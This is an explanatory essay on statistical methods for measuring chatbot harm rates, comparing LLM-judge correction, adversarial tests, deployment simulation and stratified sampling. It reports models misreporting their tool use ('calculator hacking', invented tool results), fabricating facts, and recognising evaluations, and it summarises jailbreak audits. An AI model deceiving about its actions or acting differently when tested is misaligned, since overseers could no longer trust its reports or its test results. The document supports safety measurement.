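*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for correcting an AI grader's results. The procedure assumes that human labellers agree or have a fixed way of settling disputes. A company might, for example, have a grader check 100,000 replies to people in distress and find that it flags 12 percent as harmful.

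1. People label a random subsample by hand. Of 1,000 replies, they judge 100 harmful and 900 harmless.
2. The company compares the grader's verdicts with theirs. The grader flagged 80 of the 100 harmful replies and passed 855 of the 900 harmless ones, so its sensitivity is 80 percent and its specificity 95 percent.
3. The company applies the formula: (0.12 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 9.3 percent.
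4. The company widens the confidence interval, the range that allows for chance. Counting only the chance in drawing the 100,000 replies, the interval around the uncorrected rate is 11.8 to 12.2 percent. Allowing for the uncertainty in sensitivity and specificity as well, the interval around the corrected rate is about 7.3 to 11.3 percent.

The uncorrected interval is very narrow and doesn't even include the corrected rate. The wider one extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the corrected rate. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the standard error is

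√[a(1 − a)/n + (1 − p)²·Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + p²·Se(1 − Se)/m₁] / (Se + Sp − 1)

where a is the apparent rate, n the number of graded replies, and m₀ and m₁ the numbers of harmless and harmful replies labelled by hand. Grading more replies only shrinks the first term, which is already tiny here. The denominator approaches zero for a grader that does little better than chance, and the interval then becomes enormous.

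*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gets its interval by simulation instead. The researchers redrew the data and the grader's error rates at random 10,000 times, recalculated the corrected rate each time, and kept the middle 95 percent of the results.

The company in the example may not have needed the grader. Its 1,000 hand labels alone give a rate of 10 percent, with an interval of 8.1 to 11.9 percent, which is slightly narrower than the corrected grader's. Lee and colleagues tested seven AI judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none of them, after correction, matched the precision of the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, one judge did better than the labels alone.

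The advantage of using a grader is that the company can reuse the grader's measured error rates. Next month it can grade another 100,000 replies and correct the result without new labels. Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works if the share of bad answers changes, as long as the grader's error rates stay the same.

The correction can be large in real data. *Using Fine-Tuned LLMs to Identify Indicators of Vulnerability* (2026) examined 2,977 UK police incident logs, and a language model found evidence of substance misuse in 12.8 percent of them. After people reviewed some of the labels and the researchers adjusted for the errors, the estimate fell to 5.0 percent, with an interval of 3.7 to 6.5 percent.

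### Can uncorrected rates still be compared?

If a detector has the same sensitivity and specificity for two versions of a chatbot, then

difference in apparent rates = (Se + Sp − 1) × difference in true rates

Any detector that does better than chance will therefore rank the two versions correctly, apart from sampling error. But, as with user flags, the reported change will be smaller than the real one. If the grader in the last example flagged 12 percent of replies one month and 9 percent the next, the true rate would have fallen from 9.3 to 5.3 percent. When harm is rare, a large relative improvement can almost disappear from the reported rate. If the true rate in the earlier example halved, from one harmful reply in 10,000 to one in 20,000, the reported rate would fall by only 4 percent.

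The comparison requires the same detector, the same traffic mix and stable error rates. A change in the mix can alter the overall error rate even if the detector stays the same. Suppose the detector wrongly flags one in 1,000 replies containing fiction, because it mistakes violent stories for threats, and one in 10,000 of all other replies. If fiction grows from 10 to 20 percent of traffic, the false alarm rate rises by 47 percent, though the chatbot is no more harmful than before.

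Companies also change their detectors. OpenAI says its future measurements may not be directly comparable with past ones because its tools change. At Pinterest, Dobi and colleagues keep the same version of the labelling model where they can and send a random subsample to human reviewers every day. When the rate jumps, they label the same posts again and have experts check the most influential ones before accepting that the change is real.

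Even an unchanged detector may make different errors on different models' answers. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two AI judges mark biology answers from two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judges' raw marks put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with intervals that excluded a tie. Both judges were much less reliable on Gemma's answers than on Qwen's. Correcting both models' scores with a shared estimate of each judge's errors widened Gemma's apparent deficit to 33.0 and 21.8 points.

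Fiedler also tried a method that starts from human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them. It put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 points, roughly three times the true lead. Fiedler recommends measuring a judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each model, and making weaker claims when these differ between models. The study used exam questions, but a safety grader's error rates could also differ between models if, for example, a new model writes longer or warmer replies that are harder to grade.

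False alarms can also distort comparisons between attacks in adversarial tests. Testers often count an attack as successful if the grader flags any one of many attempts. If the grader wrongly flags 2 percent of harmless replies, an attack that gets only harmless replies in 100 attempts still has an 87 percent chance of counting as a success. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest after correction for false alarms.

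## Do adversarial tests predict what ordinary users meet?

Even a perfect detector can classify only the replies collected for it, and adversarial tests collect replies to unusually risky prompts. The best evidence on whether these tests predict failures in ordinary use comes from OpenAI's study of deployment simulation. Williams and colleagues compared test scores, simulated conversations and live traffic for the same models and categories of harm.

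### Two averages over different prompts

Let p(x) be the chance that a chatbot gives a harmful reply to the prompt x. A live-traffic sample estimates the average of p over actual use:

R(live) = Σ w(x) × p(x)

where w(x) is the prompt's share of real traffic. An adversarial test estimates

R(test) = Σ v(x) × p(x)

where v(x) is the prompt's share of the test. Users determine w and the tester determines v. A tester who replaces easy prompts with harder ones will raise R(test) even if the chatbot stays the same.

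OpenAI's system cards report results on Challenging Prompts, a test made up of real prompts that led earlier models to misbehave. GPT-5.4 gave unsafe answers about self-harm on 1.3 percent of these prompts, compared with 3.7 of every 100,000 replies in live ChatGPT traffic. The test rate is about 350 times the live rate. So at most about one live prompt in 350 can be as dangerous as the average test prompt, because a larger share would by itself produce more than 3.7 unsafe replies per 100,000.

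### Replaying real conversations

For their forecasts, Williams and colleagues drew user messages at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, deleted everything after each one, and had the new model write the next reply. Grading models then checked for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven were kinds of disallowed content, such as harassment or encouraging a user's delusions, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the results of a web search. After the release, the researchers ran the same graders on the new model's real replies and compared the rates of misbehaviour with their forecasts.

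The method simulates only one reply, so it would miss the effect if a new model's warmth led people to confide more over the next ten messages. In preliminary experiments, though, simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve the forecasts.

Williams and colleagues made forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing its live results, and reconstructed what the method would have predicted for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median error across all 60 forecasts was a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a harm with a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7 per 100,000.

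An automated audit also searched the simulated replies for misbehaviour that nobody had listed yet. It would have found one new kind before release, which the researchers call "calculator hacking". GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. A fixed set of test prompts is unlikely to reveal this unless someone has already thought to test for it. But this is one fairly common behaviour, so it is weak evidence of how many rarer ones the audit would catch.

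### From a test score to a live rate

Test scores could still help forecast live rates if the two had a steady relationship. To check, Williams and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithms of the test scores and live rates of GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in each category. They then used the line to forecast GPT-5.4's live rate from its test score. The test covers nine of the 20 categories. All columns after the first two are rates per 100,000 replies.

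| Category | Unsafe on test prompts | Live rate | Forecast from the test | Forecast from simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 47.6 | 36.5 |
| Violence (graphic depictions) | 16.9% | 13.7 | 12.1 | 11.5 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 53.9 | 92.1 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 18.6 | 25.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 3.4% | 12.3 | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.9% | 15.9 | 23.7 | 15.9 |
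| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Help with non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0.7 | 12.0 |
| Extremism | 0.0% | 4.6 | 0.1 | 1.3 |

No single multiplier converts test scores into live failure rates. The test score is about 60 times the live rate for sexual content and more than 1,200 times the live rate for violence, and it is zero for two categories that had live failures. The categories also rank differently, with violence second-highest on the test but fifth-highest in live use, where sexual content ranks first.

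Converting each category separately put seven of the nine test-based forecasts within a factor of about two of the live rate. Three of these (harassment, violence and self-harm) were more accurate than the simulation's. The other two forecasts were too low by a factor of 16 or more, both in categories where GPT-5.4 had no failures on the test. When a model has no failures, the test can't distinguish a live rate of 1 per 100,000 from one of 10 per 100,000.

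The conversion also requires live rates for earlier models, which companies have but outside testers usually lack. Three earlier models are also very few points to fit a line to.

### Does the test at least get the direction right?

A company deciding whether to release a model may care less about the exact rate than about whether some harm will become more common. The table compares some of the larger changes in production with the changes on the test.

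| New model | Category | On the test | In production, per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | Help with violent wrongdoing | 1.8% → 4.1% | 35.2 → 19.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | Sexual content involving minors | 0.9% → 8.7% | 2.4 → 9.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | Hate | 15.9% → 2.1% | 38.0 → 17.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | Sexual content | 6.6% → 3.9% | 53.0 → 88.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | Hate | 2.1% → 5.7% | 17.8 → 39.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | Help with violent wrongdoing | 2.1% → 2.9% | 24.9 → 15.9 |

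When GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, help with violent wrongdoing more than doubled on the test and fell by nearly half in production. Both results can be right. Suppose that, of every 100,000 prompts, 10 are blatant requests for help with violence and 1,000 are borderline. The old model complies improperly with 2 percent of the blatant ones and 0.3 percent of the borderline ones, which makes 0.2 + 3 = 3.2 failures. The new model complies with 4 percent of the blatant ones but only 0.15 percent of the borderline ones, which makes 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9. A test made of blatant requests would show failures doubling while the live rate fell by 40 percent. (These numbers are invented, and the study doesn't establish why the two rates diverged for GPT-5.1. A change in users' requests could also have contributed.)

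Extremism scored zero on the test for all four models. In production, its rate per 100,000 went from 0.1 to 2.0, 0.8 and 4.6 from one model to the next. The early changes may be mostly chance, since a rate of 2.0 is about four replies in a sample of roughly 200,000. The last rise is harder to attribute to chance, because 4.6 per 100,000 in the much larger GPT-5.4 sample is about 32 replies.

Nine categories and three changes of model give 27 comparisons. In 13 of them, the live rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction of change correctly in 12 of those 13, and the test in 7. The simulation was right in all five cases where the two methods differed. Three of those five were extremism, where the test's rate stayed at zero, which counts as a wrong prediction. Excluding extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and the test in 7.

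In a forum summary, Williams and colleagues give these results as 92 and 54 percent and attribute them to the GPT-5.4 study. But only four of the 13 cases concern GPT-5.4, the one model whose live results they hadn't seen when they made the forecasts. The simulation was right in all four of those cases and the test in two. For the 14 smaller changes, both methods did little better than chance, with the simulation right in eight and the test in nine.

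Even when the test correctly predicts the direction of a change, it can overstate the size. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, unsafe answers about self-harm fell by 72 percent on the test, from 4.7 to 1.3 percent. In production they fell by 26 percent, from 5.0 to 3.7 per 100,000, and a drop that small could be due to chance.

### Where the simulation failed

The simplest forecast is that a new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. Williams and colleagues predicted in a preregistered plan that simulation would be more accurate than this forecast, but it was not for GPT-5.4. Simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

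The simulation predicted one kind of dishonesty better than the previous model's rate did, and another kind worse. GPT-5.2 had lied about its tools, for example by inventing a result, in 65 of every 100,000 replies. The simulation forecast 198 for GPT-5.4, and the live rate was 207. For fabricated facts, where the model presents something as true despite having indicated otherwise in its private reasoning, the rate rose from 268 to 322, but the simulation forecast only 127.

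The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, where the simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the live rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a much better guess. Williams and colleagues accept that errors this large limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

They point out that the simulation did better where it mattered most. It predicted better than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 that changed less. This is partly built into the comparison, since assuming no change works well where little changed. A company also can't know before a release which categories will change a lot, so it can't use the simulation only for those.

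The evidence that simulation predicts rates better than the adversarial test does is also weaker than it first appears. The forecasts that Williams and colleagues registered on March 6, before GPT-5.4's release, were not significantly better than the test's (p = 0.13, where p is the probability of doing at least this well if the two methods were equally good). After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts, still without looking at the live results, and p fell to 0.006. They then found an error in how they had calculated the test's forecasts. Correcting it made the test look better and raised p to 0.047. Because they made the correction after seeing the outcomes, they say the result shouldn't count as confirmation.

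### What caused the errors

Most of the largest errors came from the test set-up, not from changes in traffic. Williams and colleagues could tell because they also tested GPT-5.4 on conversations from the period when it was in service, and in some categories the results still differed widely from its live behavior. They suspect the main cause was that the test ran the model on different software from ChatGPT's, a problem they say they have since fixed.

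Tools such as web search and file editing are harder to reproduce because their results depend on changing conditions outside the conversation, and letting an unreleased model act on live systems would be risky. The researchers therefore had a second model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. A third model then compared real and simulated sessions and tried to pick the real one. At first, it wrongly picked the simulated session only 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, close to chance, when the simulating model also had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only access to outside services.

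Outsiders can try the same method with public conversations. Williams and colleagues' forecasts from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent ChatGPT traffic, but they correctly picked which of two models would have the lower rate 63.9 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, which helps a grader recognise dishonesty. Without it, the average error for the dishonesty categories rose from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, although the difference could be due to chance. The method has only been checked against OpenAI's models, and WildChat's conversations were with older OpenAI models, so it may work less well for other companies' models.

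### Can a model tell that it is being tested?

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user. Williams and colleagues gave complete GPT-5.2 transcripts to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. It classified 98.9 to 100 percent of the transcripts from conventional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.4 percent of those from real traffic and 5.1 percent of those from simulated conversations.

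The separate copy mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer under a particular file name. Many of its mistakes about real traffic involved people who were trying out the model's abilities or getting help with school assignments, and so were in a way testing it.

GPT-5.2 usually didn't mention being tested unprompted, even in tests it could have recognised if asked. Its private reasoning explicitly mentioned an evaluation of its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of transcripts from tests of scheming and cheating, compared with 0.018 percent in real traffic.

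These results don't explain why Challenging Prompts gave misleading forecasts. The conventional tests in this comparison covered coding, mathematics, technical questions, scheming and cheating, and Challenging Prompts wasn't among them. Its prompts come from real users, so they should look much less artificial. OpenAI says many of its evaluations avoid looking artificial because they draw on live traffic.

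### When an attacker chooses the prompt

All this counts against using an adversarial score to forecast ordinary use, but it is a much weaker objection if the worry is deliberate misuse. Someone who wants a chatbot to help plan an attack will try one prompt after another to find one that works, so their messages won't be typical of ordinary use.

Suppose one conversation in a million is an attempt to get help with a violent attack. Chatbot A helps with 2 percent of these attempts and chatbot B with 67 percent. All other conversations add 10 harmful replies per million conversations for each chatbot, so their live harm rates are 10.02 and 10.67 per million. Almost nobody would notice that difference in a sample of live traffic, yet B is more than 30 times as likely to help the attacker. An adversarial test would reveal the difference between the chatbots with a few dozen attempts.

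A success rate per attempt also understates what a persistent attacker can do. If each attempt independently had a 2 percent chance of success, 20 attempts would give a 33 percent chance of at least one success. In practice the attempts wouldn't be independent, since a chatbot may defend well against one request and poorly against another.

The other reason to keep adversarial tests is that some severe failures are rare. OpenAI says its simulations can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. At ChatGPT's mid-2025 volume of 2.5 billion messages a day, a failure that occurs once in 200,000 messages would happen 12,500 times a day. OpenAI therefore describes simulation as "a complement to, not a replacement for" adversarial evaluations and red-teaming.

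Outsiders can also run adversarial tests cheaply. Steel and colleagues spent about $42 on API fees for their whole audit of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Meta AI, though they also used a university computer to run the attacking model. Sampling live traffic requires the company's cooperation, whatever the budget.

### What the pooled 35 percent hides

The figure of 145 successes in 420 attacks comes from that audit. Steel and colleagues ran 60 attacks on each of seven systems, testing the public app and the API separately where both existed. The counts below are calculated from the percentages they report for English and French.

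| System | Successful attacks, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| Gemini app | 40 (67%) |
| Gemini API | 37 (62%) |
| ChatGPT API | 37 (62%) |
| ChatGPT app | 23 (38%) |
| Claude app | 4 (7%) |
| Meta AI app | 3 (5%) |
| Claude API | 1 (2%) |

Hardly any of these systems have a rate close to the pooled 35 percent. That figure weights every system equally, so it depends on which systems the auditors included. For the four apps that the public uses, the rate is 70 out of 240, or 29 percent. Leaving Gemini's two systems out of the full set would lower the pooled rate from 35 to 23 percent. Steel and colleagues say that the pooled figure blends systems that nearly always refuse with systems that routinely comply, and they base their main claims on the large gaps between products.

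Those gaps are too large to be chance. One success in 60 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 percent, still far below Gemini's. But the cause of a gap can be unclear. ChatGPT's app looked safer than its API, but the app mostly used a smaller model than the one the auditors tested through the API, so the difference may have nothing to do with the app's filters. Meta AI's low rate came largely from a filter that blocked 87 percent of the conversations, mostly at a harmless opening message. The auditors counted those blocks as resistance to attack, though the filter might also have blocked someone with an innocent question.

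The auditors repeated each combination of system, language and aim up to three times, and in 27 percent of combinations the attack succeeded in some repeats and failed in others. A single refused request is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe. The overall success rate can also stay about the same while the rates for particular harms change sharply. When Google released a newer Gemini model, the success rate through the API went from 58 to 62 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. But successful attacks aimed at self-harm content fell from 10 of 12 to 4 of 12, while those aimed at bullying a child rose from 1 of 6 to 6 of 6.

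These success rates also matter to people other than the attacker, such as a child bullied with messages that somebody got from a chatbot. But estimating the number of such victims would also require knowing how many people make these attempts.

### The dispute over ChatGPT for Teens

Some tests fall between an attack and ordinary use. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Teens, a set of protections it applies to accounts it knows or believes belong to 13-to-17-year-olds. On October 7, the advocacy group Common Sense Media released its Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, which rates the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute tested more than 4,000 prompts. It ran the same set on the same kinds of accounts before and after the launch to see what the new protections changed.

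After the launch, ChatGPT failed to refer teenagers to crisis support in more than one in four of the cases where testers thought it should have. It scored below the institute's 95 percent pass mark on three of five severe harms. However, *Not safe for kids* (Fried, 2026) reports that ChatGPT generally did not give instructions for suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, or take part in sexual role-play.

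OpenAI replied that the tests don't reflect how its safeguards work in practice. Fried reports that the company said its larger-scale data showed an increase in crisis hotline information displayed to under-18s during the period studied.

That increase doesn't contradict the institute's finding. Suppose that in one month 1,000 conversations with teenagers warrant a referral and ChatGPT makes a referral in 700 of them. The next month, 1,500 warrant a referral and ChatGPT makes a referral in 1,050. Referrals have risen by 50 percent, but ChatGPT still misses 30 percent of the conversations that warrant one. The total could also rise because OpenAI identified more accounts as belonging to minors, or because ChatGPT gave the hotline to more people who didn't need it.

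The institute's one-in-four miss rate isn't an estimate for real teenagers either, because its testers chose the prompts and decided which ones warranted a referral. The real rate would be lower if most teenagers express distress more plainly than those prompts did, and higher if they are vaguer. But the pass mark doesn't depend on how often teenagers have such conversations. A parent could reasonably want ChatGPT to respond properly to a suicidal teenager at least 95 percent of the time, even if such conversations are very rare.

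The two sides also disagree about whether the test accounts resembled real ones. The institute's testers discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert reached the parent. According to ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026), OpenAI said most of the testing may have finished before the parental controls were fully active, making the findings inaccurate. Common Sense Media, which ABC News notes receives funding from OpenAI, answered that some accounts had been linked long enough but still produced no timely alerts. The only alerts came from accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. If that is right, tests on new accounts will understate how often alerts work for long-standing users, but they fairly represent a teenager who opens an account during a crisis.

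On the same day, OpenAI published its first figures on teenagers' use of ChatGPT and *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI*, a post about new study tools and the product's early progress. Geo News' *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026) reports that the average was under 15 minutes a day and that fewer than 2 percent of teenagers used it for more than three hours without a break. These figures describe ordinary use, but they measure time, not the quality of the answers, and a teenager in crisis can get a bad answer in the first minute.

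OpenAI also reported that users took a break or ended the chat within five minutes in nearly half of the conversations where a break reminder appeared. Some of those users would have stopped anyway, so measuring the reminder's effect would require a comparison group that didn't see it.

Only OpenAI has the conversations needed to measure how often ChatGPT fails real teenagers in crisis. It would have to draw a random sample of under-18 conversations, have clinicians pick out those that warranted a referral, and count how many received one.

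## Can a stratified sample measure rare harms and still give a true rate?

A random sample of teenagers' conversations would be mostly homework and small talk. If one conversation in 1,000 warranted a referral to crisis support, clinicians would have to read about 100,000 conversations to find 100 that did. A stratified sample can reduce that work. The company divides its traffic into groups, called strata, samples the risky groups more heavily, and then weights each group's result by its share of all traffic.

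### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose reviewers check n randomly chosen replies and find no harmful ones. If the true harm rate is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3 / n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A rate above 3/n would have produced at least one harmful reply more than 95 percent of the time, so reviewers can use 3/n as an upper limit.

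If reviewers check 10,000 replies and find no harm, the harm rate could still be as high as 30 per 100,000. GPT-5.4's live rate was below that for six of the nine kinds of harmful content in OpenAI's adversarial test. Reviewers would need 300,000 clean replies to rule out a rate above 1 per 100,000.

Williams and colleagues faced a harder version of this problem when they searched about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4's live traffic for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. They assumed they would notice any new kind that occurred at least ten times. They allowed for up to ten unknown kinds and accepted a 5 percent chance of missing any of them, which leaves 0.5 percent for each. A kind expected to occur 20 times in a sample has about a 0.5 percent chance of occurring fewer than ten times. Twenty in 700,000 is 2.86 per 100,000, or roughly 0.003 percent, so the audit could rule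 out only new kinds more common than that.

The audit found none. But the true threshold is higher if the audit can overlook something that happens ten times.

Measuring a rate takes more data than ruling one out. When harm is rare, the relative standard error (the typical chance error as a share of the rate) is about 1 divided by the square root of the expected number of harmful replies. It is 50 percent with four expected cases and 10 percent with 100. For a harm that occurs in 21 of every 100,000 replies, reviewers would need to label about 476,000 random replies to get the error down to 10 percent.

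### How stratified sampling works

1. The company sorts every conversation in the sampling frame into exactly one stratum, using something it knows about all of them, such as the topic or a detector's score.
2. It counts the conversations in each stratum to get the stratum's share of the total, W.
3. It draws a random sample within each stratum, taking a larger fraction of the risky ones.
4. Reviewers label the samples. The share they find harmful in a stratum is p̂.
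5. The company multiplies each p̂ by its W and adds up the results:

R̂ = Σ W·p̂

This is the weighted average used earlier for the traffic mix, except that each stratum's rate now comes from its own sample. The estimate is right on average however the company divides the labels among the strata, as long as every stratum gets some.

OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test also concentrates on risky prompts, but it isn't a stratum in this sense because OpenAI did not draw the prompts at random from a group with a known share of traffic. There is therefore no W to multiply the test score by.

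If a stratum gets n_h labels, the variance of the estimate is

Σ W²·p(1 − p) / n_h

One more label in a stratum reduces the variance of the estimated rate by about W²·p(1 − p) / n_h². The company should move labels to strata where this reduction is larger until n_h is proportional to W√(p(1 − p)), a rule known as Neyman allocation after the statistician Jerzy Neyman. For rare harms the square root is close to √p, so conversations in a stratum with 100 times the harm rate should be about ten times as likely to get a label.

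The company doesn't know p in advance, so it has to guess from last month's results or a small pilot. A poor guess makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

Detector scores are particularly useful for defining strata. If people label random samples of both the replies that the detector flagged and those it passed, the rate needs no correction for the detector's sensitivity and specificity. A bad detector will leave more harmful replies in the passed group, which widens the margin of error, but the labels will still count them in the right proportion. (Mistakes by the human labellers remain.)

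### Four ways to spend 10,000 labels

Suppose 1 percent of a chatbot's traffic is risky, with a harm rate of 2 percent, and the other 99 percent has a harm rate of 0.001 percent. The true overall rate is

0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 0.001% = 0.021 percent

or 21 per 100,000. The company can afford to label 10,000 replies.

| Design | Labels in risky group | Labels in safe group | Relative standard error, with weights | Rate announced without weights |
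|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform sample | about 100 | about 9,900 | 69% | 0.021% |
| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 23% | 1.0% |
| Best allocation | 3,090 | 6,910 | 22% | 0.62% |
| Nearly all risky | 9,000 | 1,000 | 48% | 1.8% |

The uniform sample should contain about two harmful replies, so finding zero or four would not be unusual. A uniform sample would need about 102,000 labels instead of 10,000 to match the precision of the best allocation. An equal split is almost as precise as the best allocation, which helps a company that can only guess at the group rates. Putting nearly all the labels into the risky group is much worse, because the other group is so large that even a tiny harm rate there affects the overall rate.

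The last column gives the share of all labelled replies that reviewers would find harmful. With an equal split, a company that reported this share as its harm rate would announce 1 percent, nearly 50 times the true figure. Its only mistake would be leaving out the multiplication by W, as the labels and sampling would be sound.

### What the safe group can hide

The relative standard error of 22 percent makes the best allocation look more dependable than it is. At a harm rate of 0.001 percent, reviewers who label 6,910 replies from the safe group should find 0.07 harmful ones on average, so about 93 percent of the time they will find none. The estimate then comes entirely from the risky group and is usually close to 20 per 100,000. In most of the remaining cases, reviewers find exactly one, which adds 14 per 100,000 and raises the estimate to about 34.

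If the company finds no harmful replies among 6,910 from the safe group, the rule of three implies that the group's rate could still be as high as 43 per 100,000. That is twice the overall rate the company is trying to measure. The company would have a good estimate of the risky group's harm rate, with a relative standard error of about 13 percent, but little evidence that the safe group's rate is low.

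If the safe group's true rate were 10 per 100,000 instead of 1, the overall rate would be about 30 per 100,000. Reviewers would still have a 50 percent chance of finding no harmful replies in the safe group, and in that case the company would publish a rate of about 20 per 100,000.

Skipping the safe group amounts to assuming its rate is zero. Sharma and colleagues did something similar when they used a model to remove purely technical conversations before grading the rest for disempowerment. That is a sensible way to save money, but their rates leave out any distortion in the removed conversations.

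The same gap can arise when testers study only emergencies. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) points out that most evaluations of chatbots in mental health have concentrated on emergencies. People also ask about everyday stress, difficult relationships and how to support somebody else. If there were 50 everyday conversations for every emergency, and the chatbot failed in 1 percent of everyday conversations and 10 percent of emergencies, everyday failures would outnumber emergency failures by five to one. But each everyday failure would probably do less harm, so a company would want to report the two rates separately as well as together.

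A company can limit the problem by splitting the safe group again by detector score and labelling more of the replies with middling scores. It can also keep a small uniform sample running. Ten thousand random labels a month add up to 120,000 in a year, and if none were harmful, the upper limit on the harm rate would be 2.5 per 100,000. That limit holds only if the model and its users stay much the same all year, which is unlikely.

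### Wrong weights

In the worked example, the risky group produces about 95 percent of the harm, so the estimate depends almost entirely on that group's weight. If risky conversations grow from 1 to 2 percent of traffic and the company keeps using the old weight, it will still report 21 per 100,000 when the true rate is 41. More labels won't help, because they improve p̂ but don't change W. A company that stores a count of conversations by stratum can update its weights every week with little effort. Outside testers usually have to borrow weights from someone else's study.

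Borrowed weights have to use the same definition as the test. According to epocrates, a medical information service, researchers examined 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations and found that the share concerning mental health depended almost entirely on how they defined it. The share was 0.21 percent under a conservative definition, which required an identifiable real person seeking help for a psychological problem.

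Suppose a chatbot fails in 10 percent of conversations that meet the conservative definition. Multiplying that rate by the definition's weight, the share of all conversations that meet it, gives 21 failures per 100,000 conversations. If a tester instead took the weight from a looser definition that covers 2 percent of conversations (an invented share), the result would be 200 per 100,000. But most of the extra conversations would be about milder matters or fictional characters, and the 10 percent failure rate doesn't include them. Either definition can give a correct total if the tester uses it for both the weight and the failure rate.

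### Strata chosen after the results

A company should also fix its strata before anyone sees the labels. Suppose reviewers label 10,000 random replies and find two harmful ones, both among the 40 from late-night role-play. An analyst could then make late-night role-play one stratum, with a harm rate of 5 percent, and everything else another, with a rate of zero. The second rate would be zero only because the analyst drew the boundary around both harmful replies. If the company believed that rate, next month's reviewers would sample almost entirely from late-night role-play.

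The total can change as well. Late-night role-play was 0.4 percent of this sample. If it is 0.3 percent of all traffic, weighting by the true share lowers the estimate from 20 to 15 per 100,000. This correction is legitimate when the company has planned it. But an analyst who tries a dozen ways of dividing the traffic will find some that raise the estimate and some that lower it, and can publish the lowest. The company can prevent this by using the first sample only to choose the strata, then drawing new replies to estimate the rates.

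Even well-chosen strata can't cover conversations that haven't happened yet. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions of deployment simulation could oversample risky conversations and correct for the oversampling afterwards, but say this would still miss failures that arise from abilities the old conversations never required.

### Transluce's 157 simulated users

A tester without access to real traffic can still choose situations systematically. In August 2026 Transluce, a research organisation that studies how AI models behave, published an evaluation of chatbots' responses to people with suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. It wrote 157 simulated users, many of them deliberately difficult cases, and had them talk to 77 model variants that eight developers had released between May 2024 and July 2026. This produced more than 50,000 conversations, an average of about four for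 each pairing of user and variant.

Automated judges scored every conversation for 14 behaviours, which Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. Half of these have a well-understood effect on people in crisis. The others are less clear-cut, such as helping with creative writing about suicide when details suggest the user may be writing about themselves.

The newest models reinforced delusions or mania in about 2 to 36 percent of the conversations, depending on the model. Older models, including GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5, did so in 69 to 82 percent. Transluce found almost no cases of the newer models endorsing or facilitating suicide. The remaining problems tended to occur when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, for example by helping to write farewell notes to relatives.

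The drop in harm rates from older to newer models is good evidence of improvement, because every model faced the same simulated users. In real traffic, a change in who was asking could have caused some of the drop. But by the time of the test, the older models were available only through the API, and Transluce warns that they may have behaved differently in the apps people used.

The 2 to 36 percent comes from a test with 157 simulated users, each representing a kind of situation. The test gives a difficult and unusual situation the same weight as a common one, so the result is not a rate for users with psychosis or mania, or for chatbot users in general. It also leaves out the enormous number of conversations in which nobody is in crisis. In live ChatGPT traffic, Williams and colleagues' graders found failures in their mental-health category in 5.2 of every 100,000 GPT-5.4 replies. The two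 studies define failure differently, and one counts conversations while the other counts replies, so we can't use either figure to check the other. The gap of several hundredfold or more mostly reflects how rarely a randomly chosen reply goes to someone in such a crisis.

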